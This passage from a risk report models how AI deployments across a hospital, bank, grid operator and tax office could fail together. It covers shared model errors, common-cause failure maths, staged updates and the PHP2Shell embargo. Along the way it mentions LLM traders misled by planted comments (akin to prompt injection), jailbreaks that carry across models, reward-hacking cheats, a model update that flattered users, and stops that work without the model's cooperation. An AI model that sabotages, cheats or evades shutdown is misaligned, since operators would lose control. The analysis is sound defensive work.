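Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models was probably justified, because all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants may not have suited it. Peng and Garg have argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about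 as many people get hired and those with offers have more firms to choose from.

### The effective number of models

When models make the same mistakes, asking more of them adds less information than their number suggests. The usual measure of this is the effective number of independent models:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of models, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula comes from averaging. If N models have errors of the same typical size, the average of their answers is as reliable as the average from N_eff independent models. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so adding more models eventually improves reliability by almost nothing.

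*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports ρ for small open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When agents on the same model answered two-choice questions about common misconceptions, their errors had a correlation of about 0.70. For agents on models from different families, the correlation was 0.40. The table applies the formula to both figures.

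| Agents | ρ | Effective number of 4 | Effective number of 10 | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4 | 10 | None |
| Different models | 0.40 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Same model | 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Four sectors with four different models would therefore count as 1.8 independent sectors, compared with 1.3 if they all used the same model, which is a real but small gain. This estimate is only a rough guide here, because the hospital and the bank don't average their answers, and questions about misconceptions may produce more shared errors than ordinary work.

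Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation within a model to preference optimisation, a stage of post-training in which a model learns to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. This stage raised the correlation, ρ, from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model with 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a related one with 70 billion. Instructing ten agents on one model to take different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered ρ from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as with two model families. The hospital and the bank give their assistants very different instructions, so they may have some of this benefit even if they share a model.

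Larger commercial models can be highly correlated too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But this measure exaggerates how much the models have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for all three. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither had any particular misconception.

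Spiro also checked whether the models' biases had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT appeared and found no effect, though a small one would probably not have shown up in the data.

### When a more accurate model beats a different one

A hospital that wants to avoid failing along with the bank can choose a model that is less similar to the bank's or one that makes fewer mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how each choice affects the rate of shared errors. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong on the same case is

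p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose the bank's model is wrong on 10% of cases and the hospital is choosing among four options.

| Hospital's model | Its error rate | ρ with the bank's model | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
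| Different family, less accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% |
| Perfectly independent, equally accurate | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |

The error rates are invented, but the two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with 15 open models. A different model slightly reduces shared errors if it is equally accurate. If it makes twice as many mistakes, the hospital and the bank share more errors than they did with the same model, despite the lower correlation.

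Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from different families accepted the same false claim about as often as two models from the same family. They judged each model's verdict from its internal activations. The rate was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the activations, it was 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would learn much more from testing two particular models together than from checking that they come from different companies.

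All these tests give both models the same cases, whereas the hospital and the bank rarely see the same ones.

### Traders who believe the same story

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied a setting where all the models do respond to the same events, namely a financial market. They divide each trader's action into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders are unrelated, they largely cancel out in a big market. If they are correlated, the variance of their average is

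(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one trader's remainder. This is the formula for the effective number in another form. The first term shrinks as traders join, but the second doesn't depend on N. Ross and colleagues call it a floor, because no number of additional traders can reduce the variance below it.

To estimate the floor, the researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's decisions that responded to the gap, then compared what was left. The floor, the variance that would remain with an unlimited number of such models, was 0.010, about half the 0.021 variance of a single model's remainder.

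More capable pairs of models were more correlated, as in Kim and colleagues' data. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. The evidence for this is weaker than the statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs. The remaining part of the decisions could also include sensible reactions to the trend or to analysts' views, so some of the correlation may reflect shared good judgement.

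The researchers then put language models into a simulated market with random traders. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The language models bought when the price was below the true value and sold when it was above it. Because they were right, their similarity helped, and the price followed the true value more closely when there were more of them.

In another version, every trader received eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Adding language models now made the price less accurate. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

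The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow bad instructions from a shared source, as in a prompt injection. Each market contained only one family of language models, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues expect that mixing families would remove only the part of the correlation that comes from the model, and do little when every model reads the same false story.

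Segmentation might protect against false reports better than model diversity does. If the grid operator's assistant and the bank's rely on separate news sources, a false report has to appear in both sources to mislead both assistants. A single report could mislead both at once if they search the same web, even if they run on different models.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

The worst outcome in the running example requires all four models to fail, and correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often that happens. Suppose three models face four equally common types of question, numbered 1 to 4.

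| | Model A fails on | Model B fails on | Model C fails on | Any given pair fails together | All three fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 25% | 25% |
| No shared blind spot | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 25% | 0% |

In both rows, every model fails half the time and every pair of models has a correlation of zero. A study that reported only error rates and correlations would miss that all the models can fail at once in the first row but not in the second.

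Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) directly measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all got the same question wrong. In the June version, all 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. This looked like strong evidence that the whole industry shares blind spots.

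The result was wrong. In a September correction on the project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), Chen traced 16 of the 17 questions to grading errors and the last to an answer that was cut off. In some cases, the grading program could not match any response to the form used in the answer key, such as "x=5". After the correction, there were no questions in the mathematics, advanced science or competition programming tests that every model got wrong. The only such question was one of 124 in a general knowledge test, and the project's raters judged it ambiguous.

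This is the best evidence that today's models don't all share the same blind spots, at least on exam questions. But 67 models are much less likely than four to all miss the same question. Even for the full 67, finding no such question among 330 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9% (three divided by 330).

Faulty answer keys may also have inflated other estimates of shared error, because good models that agree on the right answer all appear to make the same mistake. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed 107 medical questions, and an audit found fault with the answer key in 65 of them. Some had a second answer that was just as defensible, and others were ambiguous or wrong. This could partly explain why more accurate models seem to agree more on their mistakes, since errors in the key make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. However, the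 auditor was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and might share the mistakes it was checking for.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six science problems on which every model in a panel agreed on an answer that the key counted as wrong, and judges four of these to be genuine shared errors. In one, all four models got the chemistry right but followed the same convention about units, giving an energy per mole when the key gave it per gram. A shared error about units would matter much more in a hospital, where the main assistant and the one checking it could both give a dose in the wrong units.

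### From wrong answers to catastrophic failures

These experiments measure wrong answers, faulty programs and bad trades, not whether different companies' models would sabotage their operators, seize control of systems or otherwise cause a catastrophe at the same time. A correlation of 0.40 between exam errors is therefore not an estimate of the chance that the bank's model would turn harmful if the hospital's did.

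Catastrophic failures could be much less correlated than wrong answers. Models often give the same wrong answer because the question is difficult or misleading for all of them. An unintended aim would instead come from a particular developer's training, and developers do much of their post-training separately. Different models might also respond to different triggers, so two harmful models could act months apart, which would give people time to react.

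Different models' failures could also be more correlated than this suggests. Developers use similar training methods, and many train on the outputs of the same stronger models, which makes their models easier to break with the same attacks. If automated graders at several companies reward undetected cheating, those companies' models may learn to cheat. Christiano assumes in his account of a correlated collapse that different systems can fail together because they face the same incentives and the same crisis.

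Testing can't show that different models fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached this conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They also concluded that the other arguments for independence aren't strong enough to take it for granted.

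For AI models too, testing is an impractical way to confirm that joint failures are as rare as independence would predict. Suppose two models each fail catastrophically on one task in a million. If their failures are independent, both will fail on the same task about once in a trillion tasks. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need about three trillion tasks without a joint failure. At a million tasks a day, that would take more than 8,000 years, and the models would be out of date within months.

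Testers can measure milder misbehaviour that happens often enough to count. They could give the four sectors' models the same opportunities to misbehave, such as a chance to fake a result or get around an access control, and record which models misbehave in which situations. If the models from all four companies misbehaved in the same situations, there would be less reason to expect that using different models would keep the sectors from failing together.

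## Calculating how much segmentation reduces risk

Engineers who design safety systems for nuclear plants also have to plan for joint failures that are too rare to test for, and they estimate the risk with a simple model. With an added term for spread, the model can be used to estimate roughly how much segmentation reduces risk.

### The beta-factor model

A reactor may have a second pump in case the first fails. If each has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and the two fail independently, both fail 0.01% of the time. But a single mistake in the maintenance manual can disable both pumps. The beta-factor model accounts for this by splitting each unit's failure probability, p, into βp, for causes that disable every unit at once, and (1 − β)p, for causes that affect only that unit. With β = 0.1, both pumps fail about 0.11% of the time, about eleven times as often as if they were independent.

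K. N. Fleming of the reactor company General Atomic introduced the model in a 1974 report. According to the NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, it was the first common-cause model that analysts used in practical risk studies. It became popular because it needs only one number besides p, and that number varies little between quite different kinds of equipment.

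The International Atomic Energy Agency's manual *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) gives 0.1 as a conservative value of β for equipment with little data, with a reasonable worst case of about 0.2 and a best case of zero. Estimates from American failure records are somewhat lower. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists five estimates for pairs of components, in which 1.7% to 4.7% of failure events hit both. Since such an event disables two units, this corresponds to a β of roughly 0.03 to 0.09. Even these figures depend on guesses about how plants test their equipment, because the β calculated from the same records is about twice as high if plants test both units together as it is if they test them in turn.

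Both manuals exclude failures that one component causes in another. Analysts model these separately. In a lecture on nuclear risk, Zio (2025) contrasts the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which was a common cause, with the 2003 blackout in north-eastern America, which was a cascade in which each failure put more load on the remaining components. For AI deployments, β therefore covers only common-cause failure, and failures that spread from one deployment to another need a separate term.

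### Adding spread between sectors

Suppose there are n sectors, and a failure that starts in one of them reaches all the others with probability s. The chance that every sector fails in a given year is then about

βp + (1 − βp) · s · [1 − (1 − (1 − β)p)ⁿ]

The parts have the following meanings:

- βp is the chance of a common-cause failure that disables every sector.
- (1 − βp) is the chance that no such failure happens that year, which keeps the formula from counting the same year twice.
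- (1 − β)p is the chance that a particular sector fails from a cause of its own.
- The square brackets give the chance that at least one of the n sectors does so. They subtract from 1 the chance that all n sectors avoid it.
- s is the chance that the failure then reaches every other sector.

If ten sectors each have a 1% chance of failing in a year and β = 0.1, the common-cause term is 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. Each sector has a 0.9% chance of failing from its own causes, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or 8.6%. If half of these failures spread everywhere, that adds about 4.3%, for a total of 4.4%. The table repeats the calculation for other values. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured p, β or s for AI deployments.

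| Chance of spread to all other sectors (s) | All ten fail in a year, β = 0.1 | All ten fail in a year, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poorly separated) | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.01 (well separated) | 0.19% | 0.55% |
| 0 (perfectly isolated) | 0.10% | 0.50% |

The formula leaves out unrelated failures that happen in the same year, but these barely change the result. The chance that all ten sectors fail independently in one year is about 3 in 10²¹. Separate failures might also start in two sectors in the same year, each with its own chance of spreading, but including this possibility only raises the 4.4% to 4.5%.

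### What better separation can and can't remove

With β = 0.1, good separation reduces the risk by a factor of 24, from 4.4% to 0.19%. Perfect isolation would remove only another 0.09 percentage points. Segmentation can reduce the spread term to zero, but the total risk never falls below βp. This minimum resembles the limit on the effective number of models and the variance floor among traders.

The two terms are equal when s is about 1.2% for β = 0.1, and about 10% for β = 0.5. Below that value of s, most of the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so the owners would do better to spend money on the shared model than on stronger segmentation. Making every deployment more reliable also helps, because both terms shrink when p falls. In the well-separated case with β = 0.1, halving p reduces the total to 0.09%, slightly below what perfect isolation would achieve at the original p.

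Surprisingly, a higher β makes total failure less likely in the top row of the table. Because p stays at 1%, fewer failures start in one sector alone when more of them come from a common cause. The chance of at least one such start drops from 8.6% to 4.9%. When failures spread easily, ten separate starting points are more dangerous than one shared one. The effect reverses when s falls below about 1/n, or 10% for ten sectors. Giving each sector a different model therefore reduces the chance of total failure only if the sectors are already fairly well separated. This agrees with Schneier's objection to running two operating systems on one network.

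### Failures that spread only part of the way

The formula assumes that a failure either stays in one sector or reaches all ten, but an intruder might well get from the hospital to the bank and no further. Suppose instead that a failure has a 50% chance of crossing the link between any two sectors. If it can spread only directly from the sector where it started, it has a 0.2% chance of reaching all nine others (0.5⁹). If it can also spread from each sector it reaches, the chance rises to 98%, because there are many routes to every sector.

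Reducing the chance for each link from 50% to 10% then lowers the chance of reaching every sector from 98% to about 0.6%, which makes complete spread about 150 times less likely. This is encouraging for owners who can't isolate sectors perfectly, but it assumes that the links fail independently. If one stolen password opens all of them, s is the chance that someone steals the password.

The number of sectors lost also matters, since losing six of ten would be a disaster too. With perfect isolation, an average of 0.1 sectors fail each year (10 × 1%), whatever the value of β. If each link instead has a 50% chance of passing a failure on directly, the average is about 0.5. Segmentation therefore prevents a lot of damage in this case, even though it hardly changes the chance of losing all ten.

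### Why β for AI is so uncertain

The model was meant for two or three backup units, so applying it to ten sectors goes beyond its intended use. It assumes that a common cause always disables every unit, which NRC found reasonably accurate for up to three or four units and too pessimistic beyond that. In the American records for 1995 to 2005 that Ma and colleagues review, 25 of the 80 common-cause events in pairs completely disabled both components. In groups of eight, only one of 42 events disabled all eight. For groups of ten, the estimates imply that about one failure event in 30,000 disables every component, equivalent to a β of roughly 0.0003. That figure is largely an extrapolation, because the records contain only one common-cause event, a partial one, in a group of that size.

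A β of 0.0003 would reduce the common-cause term from once in 1,000 years to once in about 300,000 years. But unlike pumps, which wear out gradually, copies of a model don't wear out, and a faulty update can reach all ten within minutes.

A related model, which NRC also describes, may suit AI better. It distinguishes lethal shocks, which disable every unit, from nonlethal ones, which disable each unit with a fixed probability. An outage of the provider's servers is close to a lethal shock for everyone who depends on them. A jailbreak that works on most versions of a base model is nonlethal. If it has an independent 80% chance of working in each of ten sectors, it has an 11% chance of working in all ten (0.8¹⁰). The earliest version of this model included only nonlethal shocks and underestimated how often large groups fail together, so its users added lethal ones.

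The studies of shared errors between language models suggest much higher values of β. When failures are rare, the correlation between two units' failures nearly equals their β. Begin and colleagues' correlation of 0.40 between models from different families would therefore mean a β of about 0.4 for a pair of sectors. But these studies measure wrong answers, which are poor evidence about catastrophic failures.

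Any β from 0.0003 to 0.4 is therefore defensible, and the lower limit on the risk varies by a factor of more than 1,000 across that range. Estimating the common cause layer by layer would be more useful. NRC advises analysts not to assume that different components, such as pumps that differ only in their motors, are fully independent if they contain identical parts. Analysts can instead treat the identical parts as a separate group. For the hospital and the bank, an analyst could estimate separately how often a flaw in the shared weights, an outage at the provider or a bad gateway update would disable both.

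### Attackers and recovery times

Attackers make the part of the formula that assumes independent failures much less reliable. The 3 in 10²¹ chance that all ten sectors fail from unrelated causes is meaningless if a hostile government has broken into all ten by different routes and is waiting for a war to use its access. Attackers also look for the least secure conduit, so s depends more on that conduit than on the average one.

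The formula also treats every failure as equally serious, however long it lasts. Nuclear analysts have found that recovery time can change which failures matter most. The NRC gives the example of a plant that loses outside power and then either all its emergency generators or all its station batteries. If recovery is ignored, the generator scenario is about four times as likely as the battery scenario to damage the reactor core. But losing the generators leaves about nine hours to restore power, while losing the batteries leaves 30 to 40 minutes. With recovery included, the generator scenario is about one-eleventh as likely as the battery scenario to damage the core.

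A provider outage that stops every AI assistant for three hours may be less harmful than a subtle flaw that affects fewer of them for months. An owner who uses the formula to set priorities should therefore count only failures that last longer than the sector can manage without its assistant. A tax office might manage for a week, but a hospital that no longer has enough staff to do the work by hand might manage for only an hour.

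### Sectors that need electricity

Separate computer networks don't stop failures that spread through physical dependence. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and power plants that disconnected. It describes the blackout as the most severe on the European power system in more than 20 years. Digital Substation reported that the cascade took about 90 seconds and that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

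The blackout also cut internet and telephone connections and halted transport, according to *'Multiple factors' caused 2025 Spain and Portugal blackout, says report* (2026). A small area of southern France was briefly affected, but the rest of the European power system had no disturbance.

To include this in the example, suppose that one of the ten sectors is the electricity grid, and that half of all grid failures last long enough to disable the other nine. For failures that start in any other sector, s is still 0.01. With β = 0.1, the chance that all ten fail in a year rises from 0.19% to about 0.63%. Perfect digital isolation lowers it only to 0.55%, so the limit is now more than five times βp. The 50% is invented, but in this example batteries and generators would reduce the risk far more than another firewall would.

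Segmentation is still valuable at the grid operator. If it keeps an intruder or a misbehaving assistant away from the circuit breakers, it protects all the sectors that need electricity. Spending the same amount on segmentation at the tax office would protect far less.

### When everyone buys the same protection

A repair can also create a new dependence. In June 1977, three of the four emergency diesel generators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania became unavailable. To get around an earlier fault, someone had connected the compressed-air starters of two generators to that of a third. When workers later took the third out of service for maintenance, the other two lost their air supply. The NRC cites the incident as an example of one cause disabling several components.

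Something similar could happen if all ten sectors bought the same product to isolate their AI deployments. Suppose the product reduces s to 0.001 but has a 0.1% chance each year of a failure that disables all ten sectors. CrowdStrike's security program failed in roughly this way at many organisations in 2024. The common-cause term doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Each sector's own failures are as frequent as before, so p rises to 1.1% and β to 0.18.

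| Sectors before the purchase | All ten fail in a year, before | All ten fail in a year, after |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly separated (s = 0.5) | 4.4% | 0.21% |
| Well separated (s = 0.01) | 0.19% | 0.21% |

The product is an excellent purchase for poorly separated sectors, and would be worth buying even if it failed everywhere once in 25 years. For sectors that are already well separated, it slightly increases total risk. They would benefit only if it failed everywhere less than about once in 1,300 years, which no supplier could credibly promise for a new product. Buying from different suppliers would avoid most of the added risk of a common failure, provided those suppliers don't all build on the same component.

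## Limiting and supervising the shared part

Separating sectors can't push the risk of a joint failure below the common-cause term, βp. To reduce that term, or the harm from a joint failure, owners have to deal with what the sectors share. They can slow down changes to the shared model, keep a replacement ready, practise working without the model, or find its faults sooner. Most of these measures need no new technology, but some conflict with each other, and a hospital or a bank can carry out only some of them alone.

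### Holding a model version fixed

If a hospital's provider sells dated versions of a model, the hospital can keep using the version it tested until it decides to switch to a newer one. Some developers kept using an earlier version of GPT-4o when an update made the model flatter its users.

But the hospital also misses repairs while it stays on a fixed version, and it has to repeat its tests each time it changes versions. The fixed version also keeps any flaw that was already in the weights.

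Even when the model version is fixed, other parts of the service may change. The provider can replace the filter in front of the model, and the gateway's publisher can release a new version. In 2024, CrowdStrike customers who used a setting to hold back one kind of update still received another kind that it did not cover. Before relying on a fixed version, a buyer should ask for a list of everything the provider can still change without notice.

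Fixed versions can also recreate the problem they are meant to solve, because providers eventually retire old models and customers who put off moving then all switch in the same week. A fault in the new version would affect them all at once. The four organisations in the running example would do better to agree to switch on different dates, well before the deadline.

### Updating sectors at different times

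Suppose the hospital installs a new model version first, and the bank, the grid operator and the tax office follow at intervals of one day. If the hospital notices a fault within a day, the other three can refuse the update. The wait does them very little harm if the update only adds features, but delaying a security repair leaves three sectors open to a flaw that attackers may already know.

A rough calculation shows when staging is worthwhile. Let f be the chance that the update is faulty, e the daily chance that attackers break into a sector that still has the old flaw, n the number of sectors and d the gap in days. If the first sector notices any fault in time, staging saves an average of (n − 1)f sectors from a bad update. The waiting sectors spend d, 2d, 3d and so on without the repair, or n(n − 1)d/2 days in total, and can expect e break-ins for each of those days. The benefit and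 the cost are equal when

e = 2f/(nd)

With four sectors, a gap of one day and a 1% chance of a faulty update, staging is better if the daily risk of a break-in is below 0.5%. Above that, everyone should update at once. The table compares this schedule with two others.

| Schedule for four sectors | Total time without the repair | Daily break-in risk at which staging stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| One sector a day | 6 days | 0.5% |
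| One sector first, the other three a day later | 3 days | 1% |
| One sector first, the other three an hour later | 3 hours | 24% |

Updating sectors one at a time is therefore a poor design, because updating one sector early and then all the others together gives the same warning with half the waiting. But the gap must be long enough for the fault to show. An hour is enough for an update that crashes computers, but OpenAI took about three days to begin withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The calculation also assumes that a bad update and an intruder do equal harm to a sector, which will often be wrong.

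Updating one sector at a time can also miss faults that affect other sectors. A hospital's assistant never reads loan files, so the hospital could approve a model version that misreads them. It would be safer to update a small part of every sector first, such as one ward and one bank branch, and then the rest.

### The PHP patches of October 2026

The conflict between slow and fast updates became very public in October 2026 over two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Security experts called the flaws PHP2Shell because they could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in.

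An outside audit had pointed to one of the flaws in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes why the developers didn't fix it then. Some fixes would have broken existing software or given attackers a new way to overload servers, and others would have required changes to many extensions maintained by outsiders. The security team decided by consensus and feared releasing the wrong fix. Nobody had yet found a way to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The delay was fairly reasonable given what they knew, but it left the flaw in place for about two years.

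On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the repair became urgent. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that Calif found them through an OpenAI programme that lets open-source projects use its restricted cybersecurity models. These models can also write attacks quickly once someone knows about a flaw, so the companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until they could announce them and release the patches together.

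In the meantime, the foundation staged the repair. It gave patches in confidence to the largest web hosts and to companies that package PHP for others, which could protect a large share of the web before the announcement. The secret lasted most of the ten weeks and then came apart:

- On 17 October, four days before the public patches, Amazon recorded the first attempt to use the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
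- Around 19 October, rumours appeared on social media. Calif also published a video of a working attack by mistake, and copies circulated after it deleted the original.
- Early on 21 October, the software company Chainguard published ready-to-run copies of PHP that contained the repair.
- At 14:00 UTC that day, the PHP team released the patches to everyone.

The foundation, quoted by Greig, objected to Chainguard's decision on the grounds that attackers could take the repaired copies apart to find the flaws while most users still had no repair to install. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks had justified releasing early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, finds those reports unconvincing and the decision wrong. The risk of a broken embargo grows with the number of companies that receive a repair early. If 50 companies each independently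 have a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 39%.

Attackers moved quickly after the release. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the following day. A schedule of one sector a day would have been very hard to justify at that point.

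As of 22 October, however, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no attempts succeed, and the vice-president of the German cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to be much faster. Some later succeeded. Corvin (2026) reported on 28 October in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries.

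Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives the staged release much of the credit for preventing a wave of mass break-ins, but also notes that the flaws were hard to exploit. The two explanations are hard to separate, and in December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the security industry had overreacted. A low number of break-ins doesn't answer that question, since successful precautions and an exaggerated danger would both produce one.

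The patches also missed many old systems, because the PHP team repaired only version 8.2 and later. Of 5.1 million internet addresses that the security service VirusTotal identified as running PHP, at least 758,000, or 15%, used versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. An organisation with an old, disconnected copy of an AI model could also be left without a fix if the provider repairs only its recent models.

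The PHP case suggests that AI providers, too, should release a repair in stages while the flaw is secret and give it to everybody at once when attackers learn of it. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can install a repair for the hospital without handing out a copy that attackers could study, though they might still notice that an old jailbreak has stopped working. If the weights are openly available, publishing the repaired model lets anyone compare it with the old one. A faulty repair may also be more likely for AI, because further training can alter a model's answers on subjects unrelated to the flaw, while a patch to a program usually changes a small part of the code.

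### A second model, or none

Some organisations had no good option while they waited for the PHP patches. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that one of the language's core developers called updating the only effective protection. Hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services. If a hospital learned of a dangerous flaw in its base model, had no other model and could not work without one, it would also have to choose between suspending services and using the flawed model.

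A second model from another provider helps with an outage, a government order or any flaw that the first provider needs time to repair, but the hospital has to pay for two contracts, adapt its instructions and tools to both models, and test both after every change. A second model that nobody has used for a year is unlikely to work well when it is needed. The hospital could avoid this by always sending a small share of its ordinary work through the second model.

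The arrangement fails if both models have the same problem. Services from three providers had trouble on the same day in September 2026, and models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. The arrangement can also fail if too many customers switch to the backup at once. Suppose three providers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of all AI work. If the largest fails and its customers move to the other two in proportion to their shares, each of those has to handle twice its usual load. A provider is unlikely to keep half its expensive machines idle in case that happens. The hospital's switch might therefore work in a drill but fail in a real emergency, when the bank and many other customers are switching too.

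Reserved capacity would solve this, but a cheaper solution is a small open model on the hospital's own machines, with enough capacity for urgent tasks only. The model would be less capable, but the hospital wouldn't have to compete with other customers for capacity.

The most reliable fallback is to work without AI, because this covers flaws that all models share and flaws nobody has found. It also costs the most, because the hospital needs enough staff who still know how to do the work. Suppose they can handle 60% of the normal load by hand, and the hospital has 10% spare capacity when its assistants work normally. A three-hour outage then leaves a backlog of 1.2 hours of work, which takes 12 hours to clear. A week without AI leaves a backlog of 2.8 days of work, which takes four weeks to clear. A plan that is adequate for an outage can therefore be unworkable if a flaw takes months to repair.

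Skills fade without practice, so the plan needs regular tests. A hospital might run one shift a month without its AI assistants and record which tasks fell behind. The tests should also include overruling a working assistant, because staff may find that harder than managing without one.

### Stops and circuit breakers

A hospital, a bank, a grid operator and a tax office may all use assistants that run on the same model. If the only way to stop the hospital's assistant is for the provider to switch off that model, the other three lose their assistants too, and whoever has to make that decision will probably hesitate. If each segment has its own shutdown control, a hospital manager can act on weak evidence, because a mistaken shutdown would disrupt only the hospital.

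The stop has to work without the model's cooperation. The hospital can do this by canceling the assistant's credentials and closing its connections. Telling the assistant to stop is much weaker because it relies on the model to comply. The hospital also has to find every task the assistant started elsewhere, such as a scheduled payment at the bank, because cutting off the assistant does not cancel them.

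Stopping an assistant partway through a task can do damage. If the grid operator's assistant is cut off while controlling a sequence of switches, the grid could end up in a worse state than if the sequence had finished or never started. Engineers therefore have to work out in advance a safe state for each segment to return to.

People may also be too slow to intervene. Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share when its price or price change passes a set limit. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) recommend using circuit breakers more widely in markets where most participants rely on AI, to keep a shock from reaching too many firms. They expect that authorities will need AI to operate them. They wrote the report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors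 risks to the financial system as a whole.

A circuit breaker for an AI assistant might pause it after an unusual number of payments, deleted files or refused logins in an hour. This would catch a fast, visible failure but miss an assistant that gives slightly worse advice every day, because those counts would not change.

The main drawback of circuit breakers is false alarms. If each of four circuit breakers trips wrongly on one day in a thousand, there will be about three false stops every two years. That is tolerable if they happen separately. But a storm or a financial panic makes activity unusual everywhere, and circuit breakers with similar limits might then stop the assistants in all four sectors when people need them most. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research showing a related problem in markets, where prices become much more volatile near the limit, which makes a halt more likely.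 They also warn that traders may move to other countries to avoid the rule.

Using the same base model for the assistant and its monitor would weaken the protection further. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose four layers of defence for large networks of agents: rules for the markets where agents trade, safeguards in each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They expect the combined layers to be strong enough if the layers' failures are "largely uncorrelated". Checks that run on the same model as the assistant may well not meet that condition.

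### Incident reports from several sectors

Shared reports let people in other sectors learn from one sector's failure before it affects them, and help people recognise a fault that looks like ordinary bad luck in any one place.

Suppose each sector usually gets three unexplained complaints a month about its assistant, arriving at random, and a bad model update raises that to five. The hospital alone would hardly notice, because it gets five or more complaints in about 18% of ordinary months. If four sectors pool their reports, the total rises from 12 to 20, and a total of 20 or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of months. With ten sectors, the total rises from 30 to 50, and 50 or more would occur by chance about once in 1,900 months.

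Pooling works only if the reports show what the affected assistants had in common. Someone reading about a wrong dose and a wrong loan decision needs to see whether both assistants ran on the same model version or had received a new filter that week. A useful form would record the provider, the model and its version, the gateway and the date of the last change.

Hospitals and banks have reasons to keep quiet, such as patient confidentiality, lawsuits and embarrassment. Attackers can also learn from a published report, as they could from Calif's video. A confidential channel with a short delay before publication would reduce that risk, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Reports also don't help if every sector fails on the same morning, or if they arrive as late as OpenAI's message about the Medicare portal.

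### Which rules reach AI providers

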